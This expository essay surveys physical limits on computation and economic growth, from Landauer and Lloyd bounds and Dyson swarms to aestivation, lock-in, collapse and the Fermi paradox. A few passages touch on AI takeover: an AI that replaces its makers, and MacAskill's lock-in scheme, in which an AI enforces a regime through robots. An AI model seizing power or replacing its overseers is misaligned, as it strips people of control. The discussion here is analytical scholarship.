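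Reversible computing could save much more energy. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything along the way. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs every step backwards until its memory returns to its initial state. In principle, only writing the input and the answer uses energy. But the computer needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results, and any real machine has to detect and erase errors. If a reversible computer erased one bit for every million operations, the Sun could power 1.3 × 10^53 operations a second, which is a million times the earlier figure but only 20 more doublings.

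### One kilogram of matter

Lloyd's own limit is on computing speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A computer therefore can't do more than 2E/πħ operations a second, however many processors share the work. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so its limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

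To reach this rate, the computer would have to turn all its mass into energy. A kilogram in a one-litre box would then be a plasma at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". Even with only one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more power than the Sun produces, and the computer would have to release the same amount of heat through its surface.

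*Ultimate physical limits to computation* also gives a less extreme figure for matter that stays solid. If each atomic nucleus stored one bit and worked at the speed that ordinary electromagnetic forces allow, a kilogram could do about 10^40 operations a second. At room temperature, erasing a bit in each operation would take about 170 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so such a computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible.

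*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives tighter bounds than Lloyd's, a thousand times lower for computers that work in parallel and a billion times lower for those that do one step after another. Neither makes much practical difference, because at 10^40 operations a second per kilogram, about 13,000 tonnes of matter could reach the Sun's limit of 1.3 × 10^47 operations a second. Energy therefore limits computation long before matter does, unless the computing is reversible.

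### How many doublings are left

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, published in May 2026, puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The H100's rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works out to about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the total is about 4 × 10^22. This leaves out phones, laptops and ordinary servers, but even if they doubled the total, they would change the count below by only one.

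Going from 4 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^47 takes 81 doublings. This count treats each operation as one bit erasure, which is rough and too generous, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers in ordinary circuits takes several hundred logic gates, most of which lose information. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, 71 doublings remain.

| Pace of doubling | 71 doublings | 81 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 71 years | 81 years |
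| Every seven months | 41 years | 47 years |
| First takes a year, each later one half as long as the last | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years |
| The same, but never less than a month | 7.5 years | 8.3 years |

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Much of that growth came from rising spending, so the pace is unlikely to last.

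The third row is Solomonoff's model with a faster start. Its 81st doubling takes 2.6 × 10^-17 seconds, enough time for light to travel only eight nanometres. The last row adds a minimum loop time, as Ord expects, and sets it at one month. The full series of doublings still takes about eight years, which is extraordinarily fast for a project that has to surround a star.

The doublings would have to come from using more power and using it more efficiently. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts. That works out to about 3 × 10^-13 joules per operation, more than 100 million times the Landauer limit for one bit at room temperature. Efficiency could therefore supply at most 27 of the 81 doublings, or 17 of the 71 if each operation erases 1,000 bits. In either case, the other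 54 would have to come from more power.

An explosion driven only by better chip design, with a fixed supply of electricity, would stop after 17 to 27 doublings unless chips used reversible computing or ran much colder. With more power, growth on Earth could go much further. At 10^16 watts, which would warm the planet by about 6°C, the limit is 36 to 46 doublings away.

These ceilings rule out infinite computing power, but they are too high to show that an explosion would be small or slow. On an S-curve, a quantity at a thousandth of its ceiling is still growing at 99.9% of its original rate, so the Sun's limit would have no visible effect until the last ten doublings or so. Shortages of chip factories and power stations would slow growth long before that. The ceilings also leave out better algorithms, which could get more out of each operation.

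### Computers around a star

In the late 1990s Robert Bradbury described a hypothetical computer powered by a whole star, which he called a Matrioshka brain after the nested Russian dolls. Its innermost shell of computers would catch the starlight and run hot. Each shell further out would run on the waste heat of the one inside it, at a lower temperature, until the last shell was nearly as cold as space.

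Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, tested this idea. A sphere around a star has to radiate away all the energy it receives, so its size fixes its temperature: the larger the sphere, the colder it can run. For a sphere at temperature T around a star with surface temperature T* and power L, the greatest possible rate of erasures is

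rate = (4/3) × L/(k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

This differs from the simple calculation in two ways. Heat that leaves as radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than heat passed to a solid object, which raises the limit. But starlight already contains some entropy, which the sphere must also expel. A sphere around the Sun at 300 kelvin could perform about 1.7 × 10^47 erasures a second, or 1.4 × 10^47 with a more realistic engine that Wright also considers, so the simple figure is about right.

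By the same formula, adding inner shells around the Sun does not increase the total rate of computation at the Landauer limit. Suppose that an inner shell is at 1,000 kelvin and an outer one at 300. The inner shell's rate is proportional to 1/1,000 − 1/T*, and the outer shell's to 1/300 − 1/1,000. When the two are added, the 1/1,000 terms cancel, and the total equals what the outer shell could have done alone. With less than ideal engines, inner shells reduce the total.

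Bradbury's design makes more sense for computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit, and whose energy use per operation doesn't depend on temperature. They can use the same energy several times as it passes outward through the shells. Wright calculates that five shells, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin, could get useful work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output, while a single shell can never get more than that output. Today's chips are far above the limit, so a civilisation with similar technology would have a reason to build several shells, though one with perfect computers would not.

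A single cold shell is also a poor use of material. The table applies Wright's formulas to the Sun.

| Temperature (kelvin) | Radius (Earth's distance from the Sun = 1) | Erasures per second | Area compared with 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 4.4 × 10^46 | 1/120 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 1.7 × 10^47 | 1 |
| 100 | 15 | 5.2 × 10^47 | 81 |
| 30 | 170 | 1.8 × 10^48 | 10,000 |

Cooling the sphere from 300 to 30 kelvin would give about ten times as much computing but require 10,000 times the area. If Mercury contained just enough material for the sphere at 300 kelvin, the one at 30 would need more material than all the planets contain together. Wright concludes that builders would do best with small, hot spheres. If they had too little material to catch most of the light, they should put it as close to the star as it could survive, since the extra light there would more than make up for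 the lost efficiency.

Wright's limits assume ideal equipment, including optical devices that stop the sphere from radiating heat back at the star. They also leave out the energy needed to steer a swarm and move data around it. Real machines would do worse, but a tenfold loss would remove only three or four of the doublings counted above.

### Intelligent matter and lives not lived

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first five are physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, and the merger of technology with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth until it fills the universe, reorganising matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows. Kurzweil says that how long this takes depends on whether anything can get round the speed of light.

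No known physics allows travel faster than light, and under that limit the final epoch can't continue the accelerating growth that is supposed to lead to it. A civilisation that already uses all of its star's power can get more only from other stars. The volume of space it can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which corresponds to a growth exponent p of 2/3. Its percentage growth rate then falls every year, however intelligent it is.

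Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* uses the computing power of stars to estimate how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. It assumes that a star can power 10^42 operations a second, that simulating a human mind takes 10^17, and that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars. Those stars could then support 10^38 human lives at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 for each second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans per star and gets about 10^14 lives a second.

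These numbers are within physical limits, since Bostrom's figure for one star is about a hundred-thousandth of the Landauer limit for the Sun's power output at room temperature. The ethics is much more disputed, because the total matters only to someone who thinks failing to create a happy person is a loss.

Bostrom concludes that this argument favors reducing the risk of extinction over hurrying, even though it seems to support haste. Stars last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the resources they provide, while extinction wastes all of them. He calculates that, for a utilitarian who accepts this reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

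### Bounds for the whole universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. He uses the same method as for the kilogram, but applies it to all that matter over the age of the universe. Storing information in gravity as well might raise the number of bits to 10^120, but checking this requires a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has.

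*Universal Limits on Computation*, by the physicists Krauss and Starkman, sets a bound on future computation. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies will eventually move permanently out of reach. Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light to turn whatever matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Energy beamed from more than halfway to the horizon never arrives, and the expansion weakens the beams from nearer machines. The civilisation would collect 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

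Accelerating expansion also keeps space from cooling to absolute zero, because the horizon gives off faint radiation at about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. Dividing the energy by the Landauer limit at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, the most that any civilisation could ever process in one place. If the machines computed where they found the matter and sent home only the results, they would process about a sixth as much.

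That is roughly 400 doublings from a single bit, and Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years anywhere. If the world's present AI capacity doubled every year, it would use up the total in about 300 years. Neither figure is a realistic forecast, because the speed of light would end exponential growth soon after a civilisation had used up its own star, when nearly all of that energy was still millions or billions of light years away.

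Physics also limits memory. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* cites a calculation by Bousso that no single experiment could ever access more than about 10^122 bits. A non-quantum computer could search only about 10^61 of them, because most of a larger memory would recede beyond the cosmological horizon before the search finished.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Krauss and Starkman's bound of 10^120 depends heavily on low temperatures. The Sun could power about 2 × 10^64 erasures at room temperature in its remaining five billion years or so. The bound is about 10^56 times as large, and lower temperature accounts for a factor of 10^32 of that. A civilisation might therefore do best to save its energy until the universe is colder.

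Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, use this idea to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. Old civilisations may have spread across huge regions, secured the raw materials, and gone dormant. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin and should cool to its final temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. One joule would then be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures as today.

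A civilisation would not have to wait forever, because the universe eventually stops cooling. It might even start computing earlier, after about 270 billion years, when the temperature reaches 10^-8 kelvin. Quantum effects would then replace heat as the main cause of memory errors, so further cooling would no longer make its memory more reliable. The hypothesis also assumes that a civilisation can stay united and defend its territory while dormant. It predicts that astronomers should see strong suppression of natural processes that waste useful resources.

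Charles Bennett, who invented the reversible method described above, replied with Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They accept that erasing a bit means sending entropy somewhere else, but deny that it has to go into the radiation of deep space. Any object that is not yet as disordered as it could be can absorb the entropy, losing one bit of order for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of space.

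For example, an engine running between a large hot rock and a large cooler one can power the erasures and put the resulting entropy into the cooler rock until both are equally warm. The number of bits erased depends only on how much total entropy the two rocks can still gain. The process doesn't involve the surrounding space, so running it a trillion years later erases no more bits.

Waiting helps only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference except the one between its lukewarm matter and the cooling sky. Waiting then brings the gain that Sandberg and colleagues describe. In Bennett and colleagues' model, a civilisation that uses each small drop in temperature as it occurs gains almost nothing, while one that waits until the end gains in proportion to how cold the sky has become. They doubt that even this gain would appear in a more realistic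 model, since the radiation also thins out and carries heat away ever more slowly.

The objection seems to defeat the case for sleeping now. The universe is full of hot stars and cold dust, and a civilisation that left them alone would lose usable order every year as the stars burned. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling of space gives such a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, as early as possible. The objection does not affect Krauss and Starkman's total, because they also derive it from how much entropy the collected energy could hold, without assuming when the computing happens.

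## Levelling off, collapse or expansion into space

The Sun gives off 19 trillion times the power that people use today, so physics leaves plenty of room for growth. Whether anyone will use that room is a separate question. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, sort the possible futures into four kinds of path:

- Status quo: civilisation continues in a form that people today would recognise.
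- Catastrophe: people die out, or survive without industry or even without farming.
- Technological transformation: AI, biotechnology or atom-by-atom manufacturing puts civilisation in a fundamentally different position, for better or worse.
- Astronomical: civilisation spreads beyond Earth.

One kind of path can lead into another, since a new technology might cause a catastrophe or make expansion into space possible. The singularity hypothesis is mainly a claim about how fast the third kind of path would unfold. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) draws two curves that rise to the same "posthuman" condition, one gradually and one abruptly, and calls only the abrupt one a singularity. Someone who rejects the hypothesis could therefore still expect humanity to reach that condition, but centuries later.

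Baum and colleagues think the status quo is the least likely to last. The warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and they expect catastrophe or transformation long before that.

### Eight thousand years at 2%

Economic growth cannot continue at its present rate forever. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, which is slower than it grows now. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way contains at most about 5 × 10^69 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support five or six economies the size of today's.

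Some readers objected that people can get richer by finding better uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky defends the argument against them in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. If every star in the galaxy ran as many simulated minds as Bostrom's figures for computing power allow, there would be about 10^36 of them. Each would have to be around 10^44 times as rich as a person today, and it is hard to say what that could mean.

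*This can go on pt 1 the simmer scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, accepts that 2% annual growth can't be expected to last 8,200 years. Slower growth could last far longer. At 0.2% a year, the economy would take about 81,000 years to reach the same size.

If growth at today's pace can last at most another 82 centuries, this century is one of the fastest-growing ever, unless repeated crashes keep allowing growth to restart. Other readers told Karnofsky to call them in a few thousand years. He replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, to whom the present growth rate has only just begun. This is a good defence of the claim that the period is unusual.

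The number of atoms in the galaxy limits growth, but that doesn't mean an explosion comes next. Karnofsky himself lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possibilities. He doubts that gradual stagnation is the most likely, but he bases this on Roodman's curve, with all its problems. The limit is equally consistent with growth fading away over the next two centuries. Like the limits on computing, a ceiling that high can't be used to predict whether growth will speed up or slow down this century.

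The same arithmetic limits how long an explosion could last. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years. The real limits are lower, because in 250 years nobody could reach more than the nearest few hundred thousand stars.

### Why a long plateau is hard to explain

If growth must slow, the mildest outcome would be for technology to level off somewhat above where it is today. Bostrom thinks this unlikely. He considers three reasons why technology might stop advancing before it fundamentally changes the human condition.

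The known laws of physics seem to allow much more technological progress. The remaining steps may be difficult, but if each is feasible, they would only take a long time. To stop progress for good, a barrier would have to block every route at once, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. People might also decide to stop, but that decision would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. If enforcing it took mind control or total surveillance, those technologies would themselves have transformed the human condition.

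This rests on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture: unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide.

The condition about research matters because, under Jones's equation, technology approaches a ceiling if the number of researchers shrinks along with the population, even if every further step is possible. Bostrom doesn't discuss this kind of plateau, which requires no barrier or ban. AI that could do research would remove the shortage of researchers, so the case against a plateau depends heavily on AI.

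### Choices that could become permanent

Progress would also level off at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has discovered essentially everything there is to discover. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that whoever held power at that point might keep it indefinitely.

In the past, rulers died, their successors wanted other things, and new inventions or foreign armies upset whatever they had built. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove each of these causes of change. Suppose that one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last:

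1. It trains an AI system whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
2. It makes all police and military robots obey that system.
3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Rulers could also stop ageing, or copy themselves. In his example, Stalin uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Power need not belong to one person. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could hold them for ever.

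MacAskill uses "lock-in" to mean that much less uncertainty remains about how things will turn out, even if some things still change. He guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a few years to bring many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, with little time for each.

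A regime that could hold on to power for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, which MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. Lasting a billion years this way would take 27 stages. A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each stage has only a 6% chance of surviving them all, while at 99% it has a 76% chance. To be likely to last that long, it would therefore need almost perfect control very early.

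Robin Hanson had already objected to a version of this argument from one of MacAskill's books. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members but their values still change, and that software can last forever but still "rots". Immortality alone therefore gives neither stable values nor control of the world. Hanson thinks only a sudden takeover by a single AI could produce both, and he doubts it will happen. He also warns that a central power strong enough to prevent bad values from winning might itself freeze values in place.

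The fourth step in MacAskill's scheme partly answers the point about drift, because no firm can consult a perfect copy of its founder. But the original can judge new situations only by its old understanding, and if people disputed its judgement, they would still fight over who controls the robots. These arguments make it easy to imagine a regime that lasts several centuries, but there is much less support for one that lasts billions of years. Hanson adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

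### Cities and ever faster innovation

Growth might also destroy a civilisation that depends on it. One argument for this comes from research on cities. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues compared cities of different sizes in the United States, Germany and China. *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* gives their result as

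Y = Y₀N^β

where N is a city's population and Y is some quantity measured there, such as income. For road surface, β is below 1, because people in a large city share more of it. For housing and household electricity it is about 1. For income and patents it is above 1, because a larger city gives each person more contacts. A typical value is 1.2, which means that doubling a city's size raises income per head by 15%. Crime and infectious disease also rise faster than population.

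Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, build on the growth equation that Bettencourt and colleagues derived from this:

dN/dt = (Y₀N^β − RN)/E

Here R is the amount of resources needed to maintain one person, and E is the amount needed to add one. When N is large, the first term dominates and the equation becomes the basic growth law with p = β, so any β above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity. In practice, resources would run out before then and the city would collapse, unless a major innovation changed the constants and started a new cycle of growth.

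Each restart begins with a larger city, so the next deadline comes sooner. The time between a restart and its deadline is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population at the restart. If β is 1.2, doubling that population shortens the time by 13%, and a 32-fold increase halves it.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the whole planet into one such city. Eventually the deadlines would come faster than people could innovate, and missing a single one could make civilisation collapse. They call this asymptotic burnout. The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation notices where it is heading and gives up unlimited growth for stability.

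Wong and Bartlett also write that if β is below 2, a civilisation could in theory keep meeting its deadlines for ever. This holds only if each cycle adds about the same number of people. If each cycle doubles the population, the intervals shrink by a constant factor and add up to a finite time for any β above 1. With β at 1.2 and a first cycle of 50 years, all the deadlines would fall within 390 years. The mathematics is the same as for Ord's shrinking generation times, and here it makes Wong and Bartlett's case look stronger than they claim.

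The data on cities are less helpful to them. A difference between large and small cities today does not necessarily show what happens when one city grows. *Scaling trajectories of cities* followed Swedish cities over time and found that growth raised wages by considerably more than the comparison between cities implied. Wages rose more than proportionally with population, but this effect was unreliable in labour markets of fewer than 75,000 people.

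A more basic problem is that the equation assumes that spare resources lead to more people. The demographic transition broke that link, and people in rich, crowded cities now tend to have few children. A critic in Reason called the argument "a gussied-up Malthusian parable". If the equation used economic output, which people do still reinvest, instead of population, a missed innovation would probably mean slower growth rather than collapse. Growth in world output slowed after 1973 without civilisation collapsing.

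At least one society has deliberately turned away from growth. Dutil and Dumas describe Tikopia, a small Pacific island whose people first cut down forests and wiped out several bird species. Between about 1000 and 1800 they stabilised their numbers at around 1,300. They gave up slash-and-burn farming and got rid of their pigs, which ate food that people could have eaten. They also used abortion and infanticide, and allowed only first-born sons to have children.

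Tikopia shows that a society can stop growing and last for centuries, though only with severe sacrifices. But everyone there could see the island's limits, and nobody had to persuade rival powers to stop as well. Bostrom's doubts about a permanent and universal decision apply fully to a whole planet.

### Recovery after a collapse

Whether a collapse would be permanent depends on what the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that leaves people alive but makes restoring civilisation permanently impossible. He also doubts that civilisation could go on collapsing and recovering for ever. For that to happen, something would have to bring down every advanced society without ever killing off the species, and no society could ever find a way to avoid it.

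Baum and colleagues are less confident about recovery. They think survivors would probably keep or regain farming, because seeds, books and memories would last for a while. If survivors lost it, the timing of its return might depend on the climate. For the past million years, warm periods of about 15,000 years have come roughly every 100,000 years, and people with minds like ours seem to have taken up farming in only one of the last three warm periods.

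Baum and colleagues are more worried about whether industry would recover. It arose only once, in Britain, perhaps because of an unusual combination of expensive labour, cheap coal and open-minded institutions. Survivors would find the easiest coal, oil and metal ores already gone, but they could build water wheels and dams and salvage steel from ruined cities. Baum and colleagues think industry is about as likely to recover as to be lost permanently. They drew their probability curves by hand to show how tentative these were, and nobody has better evidence, since the Industrial Revolution is the only case to study.

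Bostrom's optimism looks more reasonable on a longer timescale. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) argues that recovery could be quick compared with how long Earth will remain habitable, so even several thousand lost years would matter little. Technology might reappear even after human extinction. MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if people died out but most other mammals survived.

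Collapses also affect what astronomers could see. Haqq-Misra and colleagues have simulated collapse and recovery in their ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years, using the duty cycle, the share of a civilisation's life when it is technologically active. A civilisation with a duty cycle of 10% would be silent for 90% of its life, however long it lasted.

### Growth at the speed of light

A civilisation that avoided both collapse and stagnation would eventually run out of room on Earth and then around the Sun. After that, it could grow only by spreading. As Baum and colleagues note, the speed of light then keeps its volume from growing faster than the cube of time. If the civilisation already gets as much as it can from each region, its percentage growth rate after t years is at most 3/t:

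| Years since expansion began | Fastest growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 years |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 260,000 years |

The astronomical path would be by far the largest of the four, but after its first few centuries it would also be among the slowest. A singularity could be at most the short, steep part at its beginning. Growth within the Milky Way would slow further once a civilisation had filled the thickness of the galaxy's thin disc, because it could then spread only sideways.

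Armstrong and Sandberg designed their Mercury project as the first step of a plan to settle other galaxies. The swarm of collectors would power launchers that fire small self-copying probes at every galaxy within range. Each probe would brake on arrival, build copies of itself from local material and send them to the surrounding stars. The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of range, but they estimate that probes could reach over 100 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 99% of the speed of light.

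Sending probes to other galaxies would take surprisingly little energy. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10^20 joules, roughly what the whole world uses in ten months. Sending one to each of 4 billion galaxies would take the Sun's full output for about an hour and a half. Forethought likewise estimates that the energy needed equals minutes or hours of the Sun's full output.

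The probes are much more doubtful. Each would have to survive up to billions of years of dust collisions, slow down without help at its destination, and then rebuild an entire industry unsupervised. But if one design worked, a civilisation could launch all the probes in an afternoon and never have to repeat the effort.

### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart expects advanced civilisations to shrink rather than expand into space. In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), he notes that complexity has increased in leaps, from galaxies to living cells to brains to computer chips, and that each leap has taken place in a smaller space and run faster than the last. If this trend continues, he argues, civilisations will compress themselves into ever denser and more efficient computers until they become something like black holes, and will have little interest in the space outside.

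Part of Smart's argument is sensible. A signal from a star four light years away would seem to take four million years to reach a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, so such a mind might well keep its computers close together. But a compact civilisation would still need energy and matter, and more of both would let it compute for longer. Smart also has to assume that every civilisation, and every faction within each one, chooses to stay compact, because a single group that preferred to expand could fill the galaxy.

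Haqq-Misra and colleagues discuss a related idea, that some advanced civilisations may consume stars directly instead of collecting their light. Certain dense stars draw gas from a companion, and the philosopher Clément Vidal has suggested that a few of these pairs might be alive or artificial. Such an object would release more energy than any collector of its size could get from starlight. But gravity already explains why the gas falls, so the hypothesis would need an observation that gravity can't explain.

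### What the sky shows

If technology usually leads to explosive growth and then to expansion into space, another civilisation should have expanded already. Spreading at 1% of the speed of light, it could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. We see no sign of this, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan deepens the puzzle, because settlers could also have come from millions of other galaxies.

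Astronomers have looked for waste heat from Dyson swarms. A swarm at 300 kelvin would absorb visible starlight and give off infrared light with a wavelength of around 10 micrometres. Dust around a star does much the same, so false alarms are common.

The widest search so far covered about 100,000 galaxies in data from WISE, an infrared space telescope. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported that none turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Only 50 gave off enough infrared to be consistent with turning more than half of their starlight into waste heat, and dust around young stars probably explains most of those. Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that a galaxy-wide civilisation with some exotic source of energy would still have to get rid of waste heat. It could escape notice by radiating that heat at temperatures too low for WISE to detect, but Wright calculated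 that cold Dyson spheres use material inefficiently.

In *Project Hephaistos – II* (2024), Matías Suazo and colleagues searched about five million individual stars for Dyson swarms and found seven candidates, all small red stars. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion soon found radio sources close to three of the seven, most likely dusty galaxies far behind the stars. Sharper radio images later confirmed that one of these sources is a distant galaxy with an active black hole. No search has yet confirmed a Dyson swarm.

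These results are strong evidence that few nearby galaxies have been completely taken over. They are much weaker evidence about the Milky Way, where five million stars are a tiny sample of more than a hundred billion. The searches would also miss civilisations that use only a tiny part of their star's light, as those in all ten scenarios by Haqq-Misra and colleagues do. According to BBC Science Focus' *Why aliens are (probably) too lazy to make first contact*, the astronomer Robin Corbet thinks the explanation may be "mundane": other civilisations exist, but their technology levelled off not far above ours.

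*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson, explains the silence without any such ceiling. It starts from the idea that intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps. With n steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all rises with the nth power of time. If there are six, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so nearly all intelligent life should appear in the distant future, and humanity looks strangely early.

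Hanson and his coauthors propose that any civilisation that evolves independently must do so early, because expanding, or "loud", civilisations are already filling the universe. Once they have filled it, no new species can evolve on an empty planet. The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, how often loud civilisations appear, and how fast they spread. They estimate that loud civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

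According to the model, people don't see expanding civilisations because they spread almost as fast as their own light. If a civilisation a billion light years away expanded at 99% of the speed of light, its first light would reach Earth only about 10 million years before it arrived. At half the speed of light, the warning would be a billion years, and the altered region would be hard to overlook. The model uses the silent sky as evidence for high speeds, so the silence can't also count as a successful prediction. The model also depends on whether planets around small stars are habitable, because if they are not, humanity may not be early.

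If loud civilisations grow out of quiet ones like ours, the model implies that either humanity is alone in the Milky Way or its chances of reaching the stars are very poor. For even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in this galaxy, fewer than one in 10,000 quiet civilisations can have become loud.

A catastrophe caused by AI wouldn't by itself explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations. Forethought expects that an AI system that replaced its makers would probably build a growing civilisation of its own, and its waste heat would look the same as that of a civilisation run by its makers. For there to be no signs, the machines would also have to fail, or not want to expand.

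How much the silence counts against the singularity hypothesis therefore depends on how many civilisations have had the opportunity to expand. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that ten others in this galaxy have reached our level or that none has, and equally likely that all such civilisations have an even chance of expanding visibly or that none has any chance. If there were ten with an even chance, the probability of seeing nothing would be about one in 1,000. Seeing nothing therefore lowers the probability that civilisations have an even chance of expanding from a half to about a third, and does the same to the probability that the other ten exist.

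That reduction is modest, and it applies only to an intelligence explosion that leads to visible expansion. These searches would find nothing if an explosion transformed life on one planet and then levelled off. Confirming a Dyson swarm would be much more informative than failing to find one, because it would show that industry can grow to the scale of a star.
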